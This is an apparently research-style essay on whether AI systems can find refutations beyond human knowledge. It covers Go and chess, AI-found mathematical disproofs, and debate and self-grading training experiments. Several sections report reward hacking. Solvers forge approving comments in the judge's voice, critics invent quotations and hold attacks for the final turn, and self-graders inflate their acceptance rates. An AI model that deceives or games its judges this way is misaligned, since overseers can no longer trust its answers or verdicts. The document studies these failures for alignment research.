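### Whether people can learn what machines found

A new refutation is useful in debate only if the judge can follow it. Go and chess provide some evidence about how well people understand what machines discover.

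AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi, and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and patterns inside its network. Such correspondences may be weaker in the parts of a network that matter most for strong play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. It found that human concepts such as control of the centre could be read from the network's early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent.

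In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people some of AlphaZero's chess knowledge that people had not recognised. They searched AlphaZero's internal representations for chess concepts without deciding in advance what to look for, and selected ones that seemed new and teachable. Four grandmasters then solved chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, and tried new puzzles. Schut and colleagues concluded that players of this level could learn at least some of the knowledge. With only four participants, the study can show that such teaching is possible, but not how often it would succeed. The judges in most debates will also know much less about the subject than a grandmaster knows about chess.

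In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to score the first 60 moves of each game. A move scored 100 if it was as good as KataGo's own choice, and lost one point for each percentage point it took off the player's chance of winning.

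The quality of play changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it was the first in its game to create a sequence not found in any earlier game in their data. After AlphaGo, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60. Novel moves had been about 0.61 points worse than other moves, and this gap shrank to about 0.09. These changes are small for a single move, but they can add up because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

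Players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60 percent of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves also improved. Shin and colleagues also added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to their data, dated as if played just before AlphaGo's victory, so that copied sequences would look less novel. The increase in novelty hardly changed.

The timing suggests that AI was responsible, although the study cannot prove it. KataGo, which scored the moves, may also rate moves that resemble its own style too highly, and it would probably miss mistakes in positions it judges poorly, such as those with rings.

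Go and chess players had good reason to take unfamiliar moves seriously, because the programs that played them had beaten the strongest opponents available. The players could also study a strange move for months and see how it worked in their own games. A debate judge has no such record when an unfamiliar refutation first appears.

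## Mathematics: new refutations from language models with checkable answers

Mathematics resembles debate more closely than Go does. A refutation in mathematics is an argument or an example that someone can write down, and a language model can propose one using what it learned from human text. A program can often check the result, so the reward can be based on whether the refutation is correct. In 2026, language models disproved several conjectures that had been open for decades. An older experiment, whose program learned nothing from text, is a useful comparison.

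### A counterexample found without any text

Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, used reinforcement learning to refute published conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. One conjecture was that every connected graph with *n* points, for *n* of 3 or more, satisfies

*λ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1.*

Here λ is the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which points are linked. The matching number μ is the largest number of links, no two of which share a point.

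*Reinforcement learning for graph theory, I. Reimplementation of Wagner's approach* (2024) describes the method. A neural network with random starting weights builds a graph by going through each pair of points in turn and either linking them or not. A program scores each batch of graphs, and the network trains on the choices that produced the best ones before building the next batch. In this case, graphs with a lower λ + μ scored higher.

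The network eventually found a counterexample with 19 points, for which the conjecture requires a sum of at least 5.24. One such graph is simple enough to check by hand. It has two hubs, each linked to eight points of its own, and one more point linked to both hubs. Every link touches a hub, so μ is 2. The spectral radius is √10, or about 3.16, which makes the sum 5.16. Removing one of the outer points still leaves a counterexample, and *A Systematization of the Wagner Framework* (2024) reports one with 18 points.

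With 19 points there are 171 possible links and about 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> ways to choose among them. Tossing a coin for each link would produce the two-hub graph about once in 10<sup>44</sup> attempts. Yet according to *A Systematization of the Wagner Framework*, training of this kind needs to examine only hundreds of thousands of graphs. This is because a graph that comes close to breaking the conjecture scores better than one that doesn't, and the network can learn from it. A low starting probability is therefore a much smaller obstacle when near misses earn a better score.

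*Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) reports that the same method refuted several other conjectures. Wagner noted that the method suits simple problems that do not require a complex strategy with many steps.

### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use a language model

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, combined this kind of scoring with a language model's proposals. It works as follows:

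1. A person writes an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions, and a simple starting program that produces one.
2. The language model reads a few of the best programs so far and writes a new one.
3. The system runs the new program and the evaluator scores what it produces. Programs that crash or break the rules are thrown out.
4. The system stores the rest, keeping several separate populations so that one early success does not take over, and returns to the second step.

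The best-known result concerns cap sets, which generalise a question about the card game Set. Each card in the game has four features with three options each, and players look for three cards that, on each feature, are all alike or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no such triple. With eight features instead of four, the largest known cap set had 496 cards until FunSearch found one with 512. This refutes any claim that 496 was the maximum, and a computer can confirm it by testing every triple in the new set.

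AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. It uses stronger models than FunSearch, edits whole programs instead of one short function, and needs thousands of samples rather than around a million. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. Its developers tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It improved on the best known solution for about 20 percent of them and matched it for about 75 percent.

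Neither system changes the model's weights, so the human-text prior stays the same, but the programs in the prompt change. Suppose a record-breaking program needs ten improvements and the model makes each with probability one in a thousand. The chance of getting all ten in a single sample is 10<sup>−30</sup>. If the system saves each improvement as it appears, about 10,000 samples are enough on average, but it can do this only if each improvement raises the score. Half of Cantor's argument would refute nothing, so an evaluator that rewarded only finished refutations would give it no credit.

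### Conjectures that no single example can refute

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is roughly that if a polynomial map changes volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. As Adamczewski and Bloom report, Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions on 19 July 2026 and said that it was discovered using Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Such a counterexample is hard to find, but a computer algebra program can easily check it by calculating the volume factor and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place.

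Other conjectures make claims about all sufficiently large cases, so refuting them takes a proof. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI announced a disproof in May 2026, and Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) notes that it came from a general-purpose model. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) counts the result as a significant autonomous contribution by AI, and Bloom calls it and two other AI solutions a watershed.

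The disproof was 18 pages long. Writing it later in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of that length came from a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite. The disproof therefore relied on existing mathematics and combined already written steps in a new way. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution from this period that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

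GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, produced two more disproofs while Adamczewski and Bloom were testing it. The first concerns a 1931 problem that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It is about sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two have this property, as in {1, 2, 4, 8} for *n* = 4. So does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22.

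Astra proved that no fixed fraction works by showing that for every fraction, however small, some set goes below it. No single set could have shown this, since Erdős could have replied that the true fraction was a little smaller. An evaluator like FunSearch's could have found better and better sets without refuting him. Astra's proof uses linear algebra to build a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero, then turns them into sets. It does not indicate how large *n* must be before a given fraction fails.

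The other disproof answers a question of Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi. A graph is bipartite if you can colour its points with two colours so that linked points always differ. Suppose that deleting at most *f*(*n*) links is enough to make any *n* points of an infinite graph bipartite. The three mathematicians suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly *f*(*n*) grew. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if *f*(*n*) grows slowly enough. Its proof deletes a few links at a time, removing longer and longer odd cycles until two colours are enough. It then restores the links in stages while controlling where the third colour is needed.

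### Counting the failures

Announcements of AI results in mathematics usually leave out the failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, puts the cost of finding ten solutions at roughly $2,000. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. OpenAI did not disclose how many or what those attempts cost.

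Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark partly to fix this. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. No person helped during an attempt, but the models had offline copies of 476,000 mathematics papers.

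Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. It disproved the conjecture about sums in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384, and the one about colouring in all six, which cost between $47 and $271 each. Adamczewski and Bloom think the six colouring disproofs contain three distinct arguments, so Astra did not depend on one lucky idea. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so reporting only the successes would have understated the cost nearly fiftyfold.

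The failures do not show that the other conjectures are out of reach. Astra completed two to five attempts on 56 of the unsolved ones. Even after five failures, the chance of success on a single attempt could be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them through a large release from OpenAI earlier that month.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier experiment that had a similar success rate on a less selective list. An AI system attempted all 353 statements about Erdős problems that people had written in Lean at the time, and it resolved nine. The system disproved one conjecture under one definition of "density" and proved it under another, and a third version remains open.

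### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. That is roughly one family for every eleven problems, although some families report only partial progress. An average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough.

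About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The logic of these proofs is very probably sound, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about the August results. The rest have ordinary written proofs, and OpenAI warned that some could contain errors.

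OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, drawing on Retraction Watch, explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

The collection also includes claimed refutations. One summary that thezvi quotes describes a result that overturns Hadwiger's conjecture, a famous claim about how many colours a graph needs. A Lean proof should make such a result much more trustworthy.

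It is unclear how much people contributed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one AI agent answering one prompt. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists exceptions to the standard procedure, including a result about the Riemann zeta function that a person edited for readability. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. If so, the model was looking for false claims as well as refuting them, but OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s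 question about this.

### Errors in written proofs

Finding a mistake in someone else's proof is the mathematical task most like Bob's. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* gives a good example, in which a model found a flaw in a cryptography preprint. A definition required a property to hold in every case, but the construction guaranteed it only with high probability. Experts confirmed that this broke the proof. The flaw was new to them, but comparing a definition with its later use is a standard way to check a paper, so this is a new instance of a pattern people have already written.

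OpenAI's sign error was also a familiar kind of mistake. Once someone points to the line, a judge can check it without understanding the rest of the paper, which makes it an excellent leaf claim. But OpenAI had published the papers without noticing the error, and accounts differ on whether the company's own audit or outside experts caught it.

An author can be confident in a proof that is wrong, even after careful work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts at all ten problems in the first round of First Proof, where experts had to judge ordinary written arguments. OpenAI thought at least five attempts were likely to be correct. It had also been confident about another, but experts found an error in it, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports.

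### How far the models went beyond human text

The table compares the main cases. The grades for the 2026 results are provisional, because experts are still working through the proofs.

| Case | Grade of novelty | What checked it | Known failures | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner's graph | New instance | A program that computed λ and μ | Probably hundreds of thousands of graphs | Chose the conjecture and designed the score |
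| FunSearch's cap set | New instance | A program that tested triples | Most of about a million programs | Wrote the evaluator and starting program |
| Jacobian conjecture | New instance | Direct calculation | Unknown | Alpöge worked with the model, but how much he guided it is unclear |
| Unit distances | New combination | Mathematicians, then Lean | Not disclosed | Checked the proof and formalised it later |
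| Distinct sums | Probably a new combination | Lean | 2 of Astra's 4 attempts | Chose the problem and checked its formal statement |
| Graph colouring | Probably a new combination | Lean | None of Astra's 6 attempts; one by each of four other models | Chose the problem and checked its formal statement |
| October manuscripts | Mixed, mostly not yet assessed | Lean for about 42% of main results | Most of about 4,000 problems | Selected the results and edited at least one |

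These cases rule out the strongest version of the worry about pretraining, that a model trained on human text can only repeat refutations people have written. No proof of any of the 68 benchmark conjectures was known in August 2026. In the colouring problem, the experts had suspected the opposite of what Astra proved. None of these cases clearly required a new concept, whereas Cantor's did.

The results do not show how often a base model would have produced the same arguments. Astra had received further training and could work for many hours on each attempt. It could also use Lean to check each small step before building on it, which a debater in most subjects cannot do. The other four models had the same tools and time limit but solved nothing, so tools and time alone do not explain Astra's success.

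Sometimes a refutation may be missing mainly because nobody has asked a model for one. One of OpenAI's August results was that nonsofic groups exist, which means that finite arrangements can't, in a certain sense, approximate every group. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk, who pointed out that two earlier models had since proved this in ordinary chats. This is encouraging for debate, where Bob has to look for a flaw in every claim Alice makes. But the people who tried the earlier models already knew the problem had a solution, which may have made them more persistent.

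### Why the checker matters so much

Astra could fail 66 times in the benchmark without misleading anyone, because Lean accepted only real proofs. Even so, the checking program needed careful design to block tricks such as changing a definition to make the conjecture trivially true or assuming the desired result.

An expert reading the same work would be a less reliable source of reward. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told *Scientific American* that if a stranger had emailed him some of the October manuscripts, he would probably have deleted them. Another mathematician could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found only seven notable. Such a judge might easily reject a correct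 but badly written refutation, whereas Lean would accept it if someone could formalise it.

False refutations are a larger problem when most attempts fail. Suppose Astra had written a persuasive informal argument for each of the 68 conjectures, with two correct and 66 wrong. A judge who accepted 90 percent of correct arguments and only 10 percent of wrong ones would accept about 1.8 correct arguments and 6.6 wrong ones. Training on that judge's verdicts would reward wrong arguments nearly four times as often as correct ones. In mathematics, developers can avoid this by requiring formal proofs, but for a disputed research plan or immigration policy, they would have to rely on the judge.

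## Experiments that train on verdicts without ground truth

Since 2024, several teams have trained language models on a judge's verdicts, or imitated such training, in subjects where the teams knew the right answers. They mostly kept those answers out of the reward and used them to check the results, so they could see when the reward kept rising but the answers stopped improving.

### Debate training on competition mathematics

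Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, came closest to the 2018 proposal, because both debaters learned from the judge's verdict. They used problems similar to those in the AIME competition, half for training and half for testing. The judge, a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67 percent of the test problems by itself. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge only had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right.

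| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, without Bob | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45 percent of the difference between training on verdicts alone and training on true answers. The improvement was small, at two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by counting several solutions to the same problem as independent. The comparison rests on three runs without Bob, four with Bob and one with true answers.

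More importantly, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob. Without him, it fell after the peak while her reward kept rising, which is reward hacking. Developers who lack true answers cannot tell when to stop training, so this stability would be useful to them.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth:

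*MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).*

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. If Alice answers 70 of 100 problems correctly, and the judge accepts 63 of her right answers and 12 of her wrong ones, the coefficient is about 0.53. If she then learns to get 27 of the 30 wrong answers accepted, her reward rises from 75 to 90 percent, but the coefficient falls to 0 because the judge now accepts 90 percent of both right and wrong answers. The coefficient declined steadily in the runs without Bob but held up for much longer in the runs with him.

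Without an opponent, Alice's methods were crude. In her solutions, she wrote comments approving her own steps as if they came from the judge or Bob. By 30 percent of the way through training, she did this in about 90 percent of her solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters remain. She assumed letter 9 was always typed next, and the judge agreed with her. The refutation is that letter 9 may already be finished, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2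 possible orders instead of one, which brings the total to 704. The problem comes from the 1988 AIME, so the correct count has been in print for decades.

Bob could be precise with a limit of 100 words. In another example, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. She turned the problem into a cubic equation that needed three positive solutions, and got a minimum of about 15.86. Bob replied that the equation has only one real solution at her chosen point, so no three numbers give that value. He was right, since the true minimum is about 15.97, and the judge ruled against Alice. Checking whether a claimed minimum can occur is standard, so Bob's refutation was a new instance of a pattern humans had already written down.

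### Why critics won until their critiques were short

In preliminary runs, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards long arguments. Bob gains whenever a solution is rejected, even a correct one. He can pad a critique on any problem, whereas finding a real error requires new work each time and is impossible when Alice hasn't made one. Once Bob wins nearly every time, Alice earns almost the same reward for right and wrong solutions, so she has little to learn from.

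Kenton and colleagues fixed this by telling Bob to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracting a penalty proportional to any excess. All three limits gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words Bob became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated the game again. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict the players.

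The limits did not make Bob honest. Some of his critiques pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped, while others complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. His prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded. When the judge could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under fifty words, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and accusing her of misreading the problem. His valid objections to her mathematics mostly concerned copying mistakes.

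A word limit also makes it harder to present refutations that no human has written. Bob needed fewer than 100 words to show that Alice's minimum was impossible, because the judge already knew what a root of an equation was. A debater whose argument depends on a new concept would have to explain the concept first. Kenton and colleagues recognise that their limits can keep Bob from explaining even an ordinary error if it is subtle.

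Another of their results may explain why tricks spread so easily. When they trained on true answers, Alice's reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. When they trained on verdicts, the difference was much smaller. This contrast was even clearer with only a fifth of the training problems. Their explanation is that a judge may make the same mistakes on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, Bob can earn reward with the same trick in every debate, but with a particular refutation only when Alice makes the matching mistake.

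### A critic trained with the true answers

Bob also stopped improving early. Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training and found that Bob made no consistent progress after roughly the first quarter of training, and Alice made none after about 40 percent. To test whether Bob could do better, they froze Alice and trained Bob with rewards based on the true answers.

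In one run, Bob earned a reward for correctly saying whether Alice's answer was right. He learned to do this reasonably well, including on new problems. In a separate run, he addressed the usual frozen judge and earned a reward when the judge reached the true verdict, so he had to defend Alice when she was right and attack her when she was wrong. His reward rose only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, but they did not investigate the cause.

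This is discouraging because persuading the judge was still hard, even though Bob's reward now favoured the truth and the first run had shown that the model could usually tell which answers were right.

The two runs do not show that Bob had good refutations that the judge ignored. He could have recognised a wrong answer by solving the problem himself and getting a different number, without knowing where Alice had gone wrong. The judge would then face two conflicting solutions. To test which explanation is right, someone could write correct refutations of Alice's mistakes and count how often the judge accepts them. If it accepted most of them, the main limitation would be Bob's ability to find or explain the flaw.

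Debate training can produce a better solver while the refutations remain false, so Alice's accuracy is a poor guide to what Bob has learned. In a test with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to mislead the judge. Training soon overcame Alice's instruction, and her accuracy reached roughly the same peak as in ordinary debate. But Bob kept inventing errors, the judge kept believing him, and the verdicts were worse.

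### Whether training the critic adds anything

Another 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, shows the same split more sharply. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier mathematics problems and limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Accuracy rose, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the game, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

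Accuracy can still rise under these conditions if correct solutions keep some advantage. Suppose the critic's attacks reduce the judge's acceptance rate from 90 to 20 percent for correct solutions and from 40 to 5 percent for wrong ones. A correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted, so training can favour it. Meanwhile, the critic learns to attack any solution in the same way.

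Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for the critic's contribution without updating any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model judged every pair, and the team then selected the solution that did best against strong critiques. With unlimited selection, this comes to

*max over a of min over c of J(a, c),*

where J(a, c) is the judge's probability that solution *a* is right after reading critique *c*. Adding 20 rebuttals to every critique brought the total to about 52,500 replies per question, at a cost of about $500. The main tests covered 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles.

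When Arcadia Alignment selected programming solutions by the judge's opinion alone, the solutions won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critique reversed this. Using the most damaging of ten sampled critiques gave no significant gain over using an ordinary one. Rebuttals helped in programming and the puzzles but lowered accuracy in formal proof.

Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion in early experiments, where critics that did not learn did no better than having no critic. The difference may come from how strongly the solver is optimized to win. Alice has many more opportunities to find weaknesses in a fixed critic over thousands of training steps than when selecting among 50 solutions. Arcadia Alignment also says that its sampling noise could hide a small benefit from stronger critics.

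The best-of-ten result provides very little evidence either way about unwritten refutations. The minimum in the formula is taken over only the critiques the model wrote, and a set of 50 would almost never include a very rare refutation. Actual training could gradually make an unlikely argument more common, which selection from a fixed set cannot do.

Arcadia Alignment noticed one way a true refutation can lose. Its critics had no private reasoning, so they often announced several flaws and withdrew them one by one before finding a real error. By then the judge had good reason to distrust them. A critic working towards an unfamiliar argument would probably make more false starts, so private reasoning may matter most for the refutations that are hardest to find.

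Elasky and colleagues also did not train any models. In the three model pairs where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, so their verdicts would be useful labels for training. But the critic in these debates could agree with a solution. Critics are usually trained with a reward that depends on the solution being rejected, which would take away that option and might make the labels less useful.

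### An early result with hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes the first success at training debaters this way. Two copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, defended opposite answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the parts of the story that they quoted. The debaters first learned from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. They then learned from their own debates, with the judge's confidence as the reward.

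Training models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not. Arnesen and colleagues then gave the judge speeches from two advisers, one for each answer, who could not see each other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between debate and a single adviser. Since this setup differed from debate mainly in leaving out replies, hearing both sides seems to have mattered more than refutation. Any quotation that settled a question was already in the story, and the model had seen people argue in the same format, so the model had little need to go beyond human text.

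Later work has moved towards more complicated games, though their answers can still be checked. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to test prover-estimator debate on long-context reasoning tasks. This is the protocol in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues. Guan and Hou present their results as a study of misaligned incentives.

### Models that grade themselves

Without an opponent, the verdict reward is easier to exploit. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B write several answers to school mathematics questions and judge each one. Training then made the accepted answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Zhou calls this self-play, although no second player argues against the answer. After two rounds, the model accepted 94 percent of its answers, up from 72 percent, but its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent.

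A short calculation shows how far the two figures can drift apart. If *q* is the share of correct answers, the share the judge accepts is

*q × P(accept | right) + (1 − q) × P(accept | wrong).*

Subtracting *q* gives the judge's overestimate, which cannot exceed 1 − *q*. With accuracy at 20 percent, the judge can overestimate by up to 80 points, and here it overestimated by about 74. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. When models could reason at length and started with 76 to 88 percent accuracy, the overestimate was only 9 to 13 points. The 74-point overestimate therefore comes from a weakened model, but it may be a fair guide to questions that a capable model usually gets wrong. A false belief that nobody has refuted could easily produce such questions.

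The wrong answers also fooled other judges. A panel of three models from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 55 percent of the wrong ones in the most favourable of three runs. Training directly on that panel's verdicts raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41 to 73 percent, and a larger model not used in the training also accepted wrong answers more often. Hacking was not inevitable, however. When Zhou repeated the self-grading experiment with Google's Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate rose clearly in only three of five runs.

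Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show that self-grading can work very well for a while. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on similar school mathematics. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost as quickly as with rewards based on the true answers. The model probably had much of the necessary ability already, since most problems of this kind are well represented in human text.

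When Rentschler and Roberts continued training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions repeated their final answers or contained claims that no other conclusion was logical. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

Rentschler and Roberts kept accuracy stable by showing the grader the true answer to 10 percent of questions before asking whether the solution was correct. When they did this for 1 percent of questions, accuracy declined only slightly.

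The logarithm may help explain why so few were enough. On an ordinary question, raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only about 0.1 to the reward. If the grader can identify the true answer, it might give a right solution 0.99 and a wrong one 0.001, a difference of about 6.9 in reward. One such question could have as much influence as about 70 ordinary ones. These probabilities are invented, but the training method preserves such differences because it subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the spread.

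### Making the judge commit to an answer first

Zhou also found a remedy for judges that approve whatever looks plausible. Telling the judge to work out the problem again helped little, and it still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. The judge then accepted only 1.2 percent of the wrong answers, even though the proposed answer was visible throughout. Its own answer was correct 97 percent of the time. The judge could already solve these problems, but the proposed answer had influenced its working.

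A judge that answers each question independently and accepts only exact matches to its own answer can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its rate of accepting wrong answers therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions. That limit was about 7 percent here, but the judge accepted 72 percent of wrong answers, so it was not working independently.

In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the proposed answer. Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, and across three runs the judge accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers in the tests. This stopped the model from being rewarded for convincing mistakes, but its accuracy hardly changed.

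The benefit of committing first also depends on whether the judge can solve the problem. Zhou tested this by having judges choose among 16 candidate programs. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first reduced the overestimate from 38 to 23 percentage points. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the overestimate grew from 59 to 64 points.

In a debate about a false belief that nobody has refuted, even a very capable judge might behave like the smaller one. It would probably commit to the false belief, see that Alice agreed, and accept her answer. If Bob then produced a correct refutation, the judge could be harder to persuade because of its earlier commitment. Zhou's rule also requires a short answer that the judge can match exactly, such as "704", so it can't be applied to a refutation of a research plan.

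### Why majority votes cannot reward a rare refutation

Developers can also replace the judge with a vote. The model answers the same question many times, and training rewards every reply that gives the most common answer. On questions the model usually gets right, the most common answer is a sensible substitute for the true one. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which discussion between several models was no better for reasoning than a majority vote over the same number of replies.

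Training on a majority vote reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often. If the model usually gives the wrong answer, training makes the right one even rarer. A panel of judges similarly amplifies a mistake that most of them share.

A refutation that no human has written would almost never win a majority vote. If each reply contains it with probability 0.00001, the chance that at least eight of 15 replies do is about 6 × 10<sup>−37</sup>. When fewer than eight do, any reply that contains the refutation disagrees with the majority and gets no reward. Training on the majority vote would therefore discourage the refutation even when Bob produced it, whereas a biased judge would at least reward it sometimes.

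Letting judges deliberate before they vote may not help a correct minority prevail. Carro and colleagues had panels of model judges deliberate after reading a debate. When all the judges were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority changed their position more often than judges in a mistaken minority did. The opposite was true of panels that mixed different models, which is a reason to prefer mixed panels for unfamiliar arguments.

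### What these experiments did and did not measure

All of these experiments use questions with known answers, because detecting reward hacking requires them. They therefore measure how often an answer or verdict was right, not whether anyone had made the same objection before.

| Experiment | Source of the right answers | Main measures | Closest look at refutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Stored answers to competition problems | Accuracy, reward and MCC | Read critiques for real errors, quibbles and bluffs |
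| Debate training with Qwen3-30B-A3B | Stored answers to mathematics problems | Accuracy and the rejection of right solutions | Read transcripts for spurious objections |
| Arcadia Alignment | Program tests, a proof checker and puzzle solutions | Accuracy and win rate | Compared ordinary critiques with the strongest of ten |
| Elasky and colleagues | Program tests and puzzle solutions | Correct classification of answers | Examined whether judges checked critics' claims |
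| Arnesen and colleagues | Marked answers to reading questions | Judge accuracy and win rate | Compared debate with advisers who could not reply |
| Zhou | Stored answers and program tests | Acceptance rate and accuracy | None, since there was no critic |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Stored answers to school mathematics | Reward and accuracy | None, since there was no critic |

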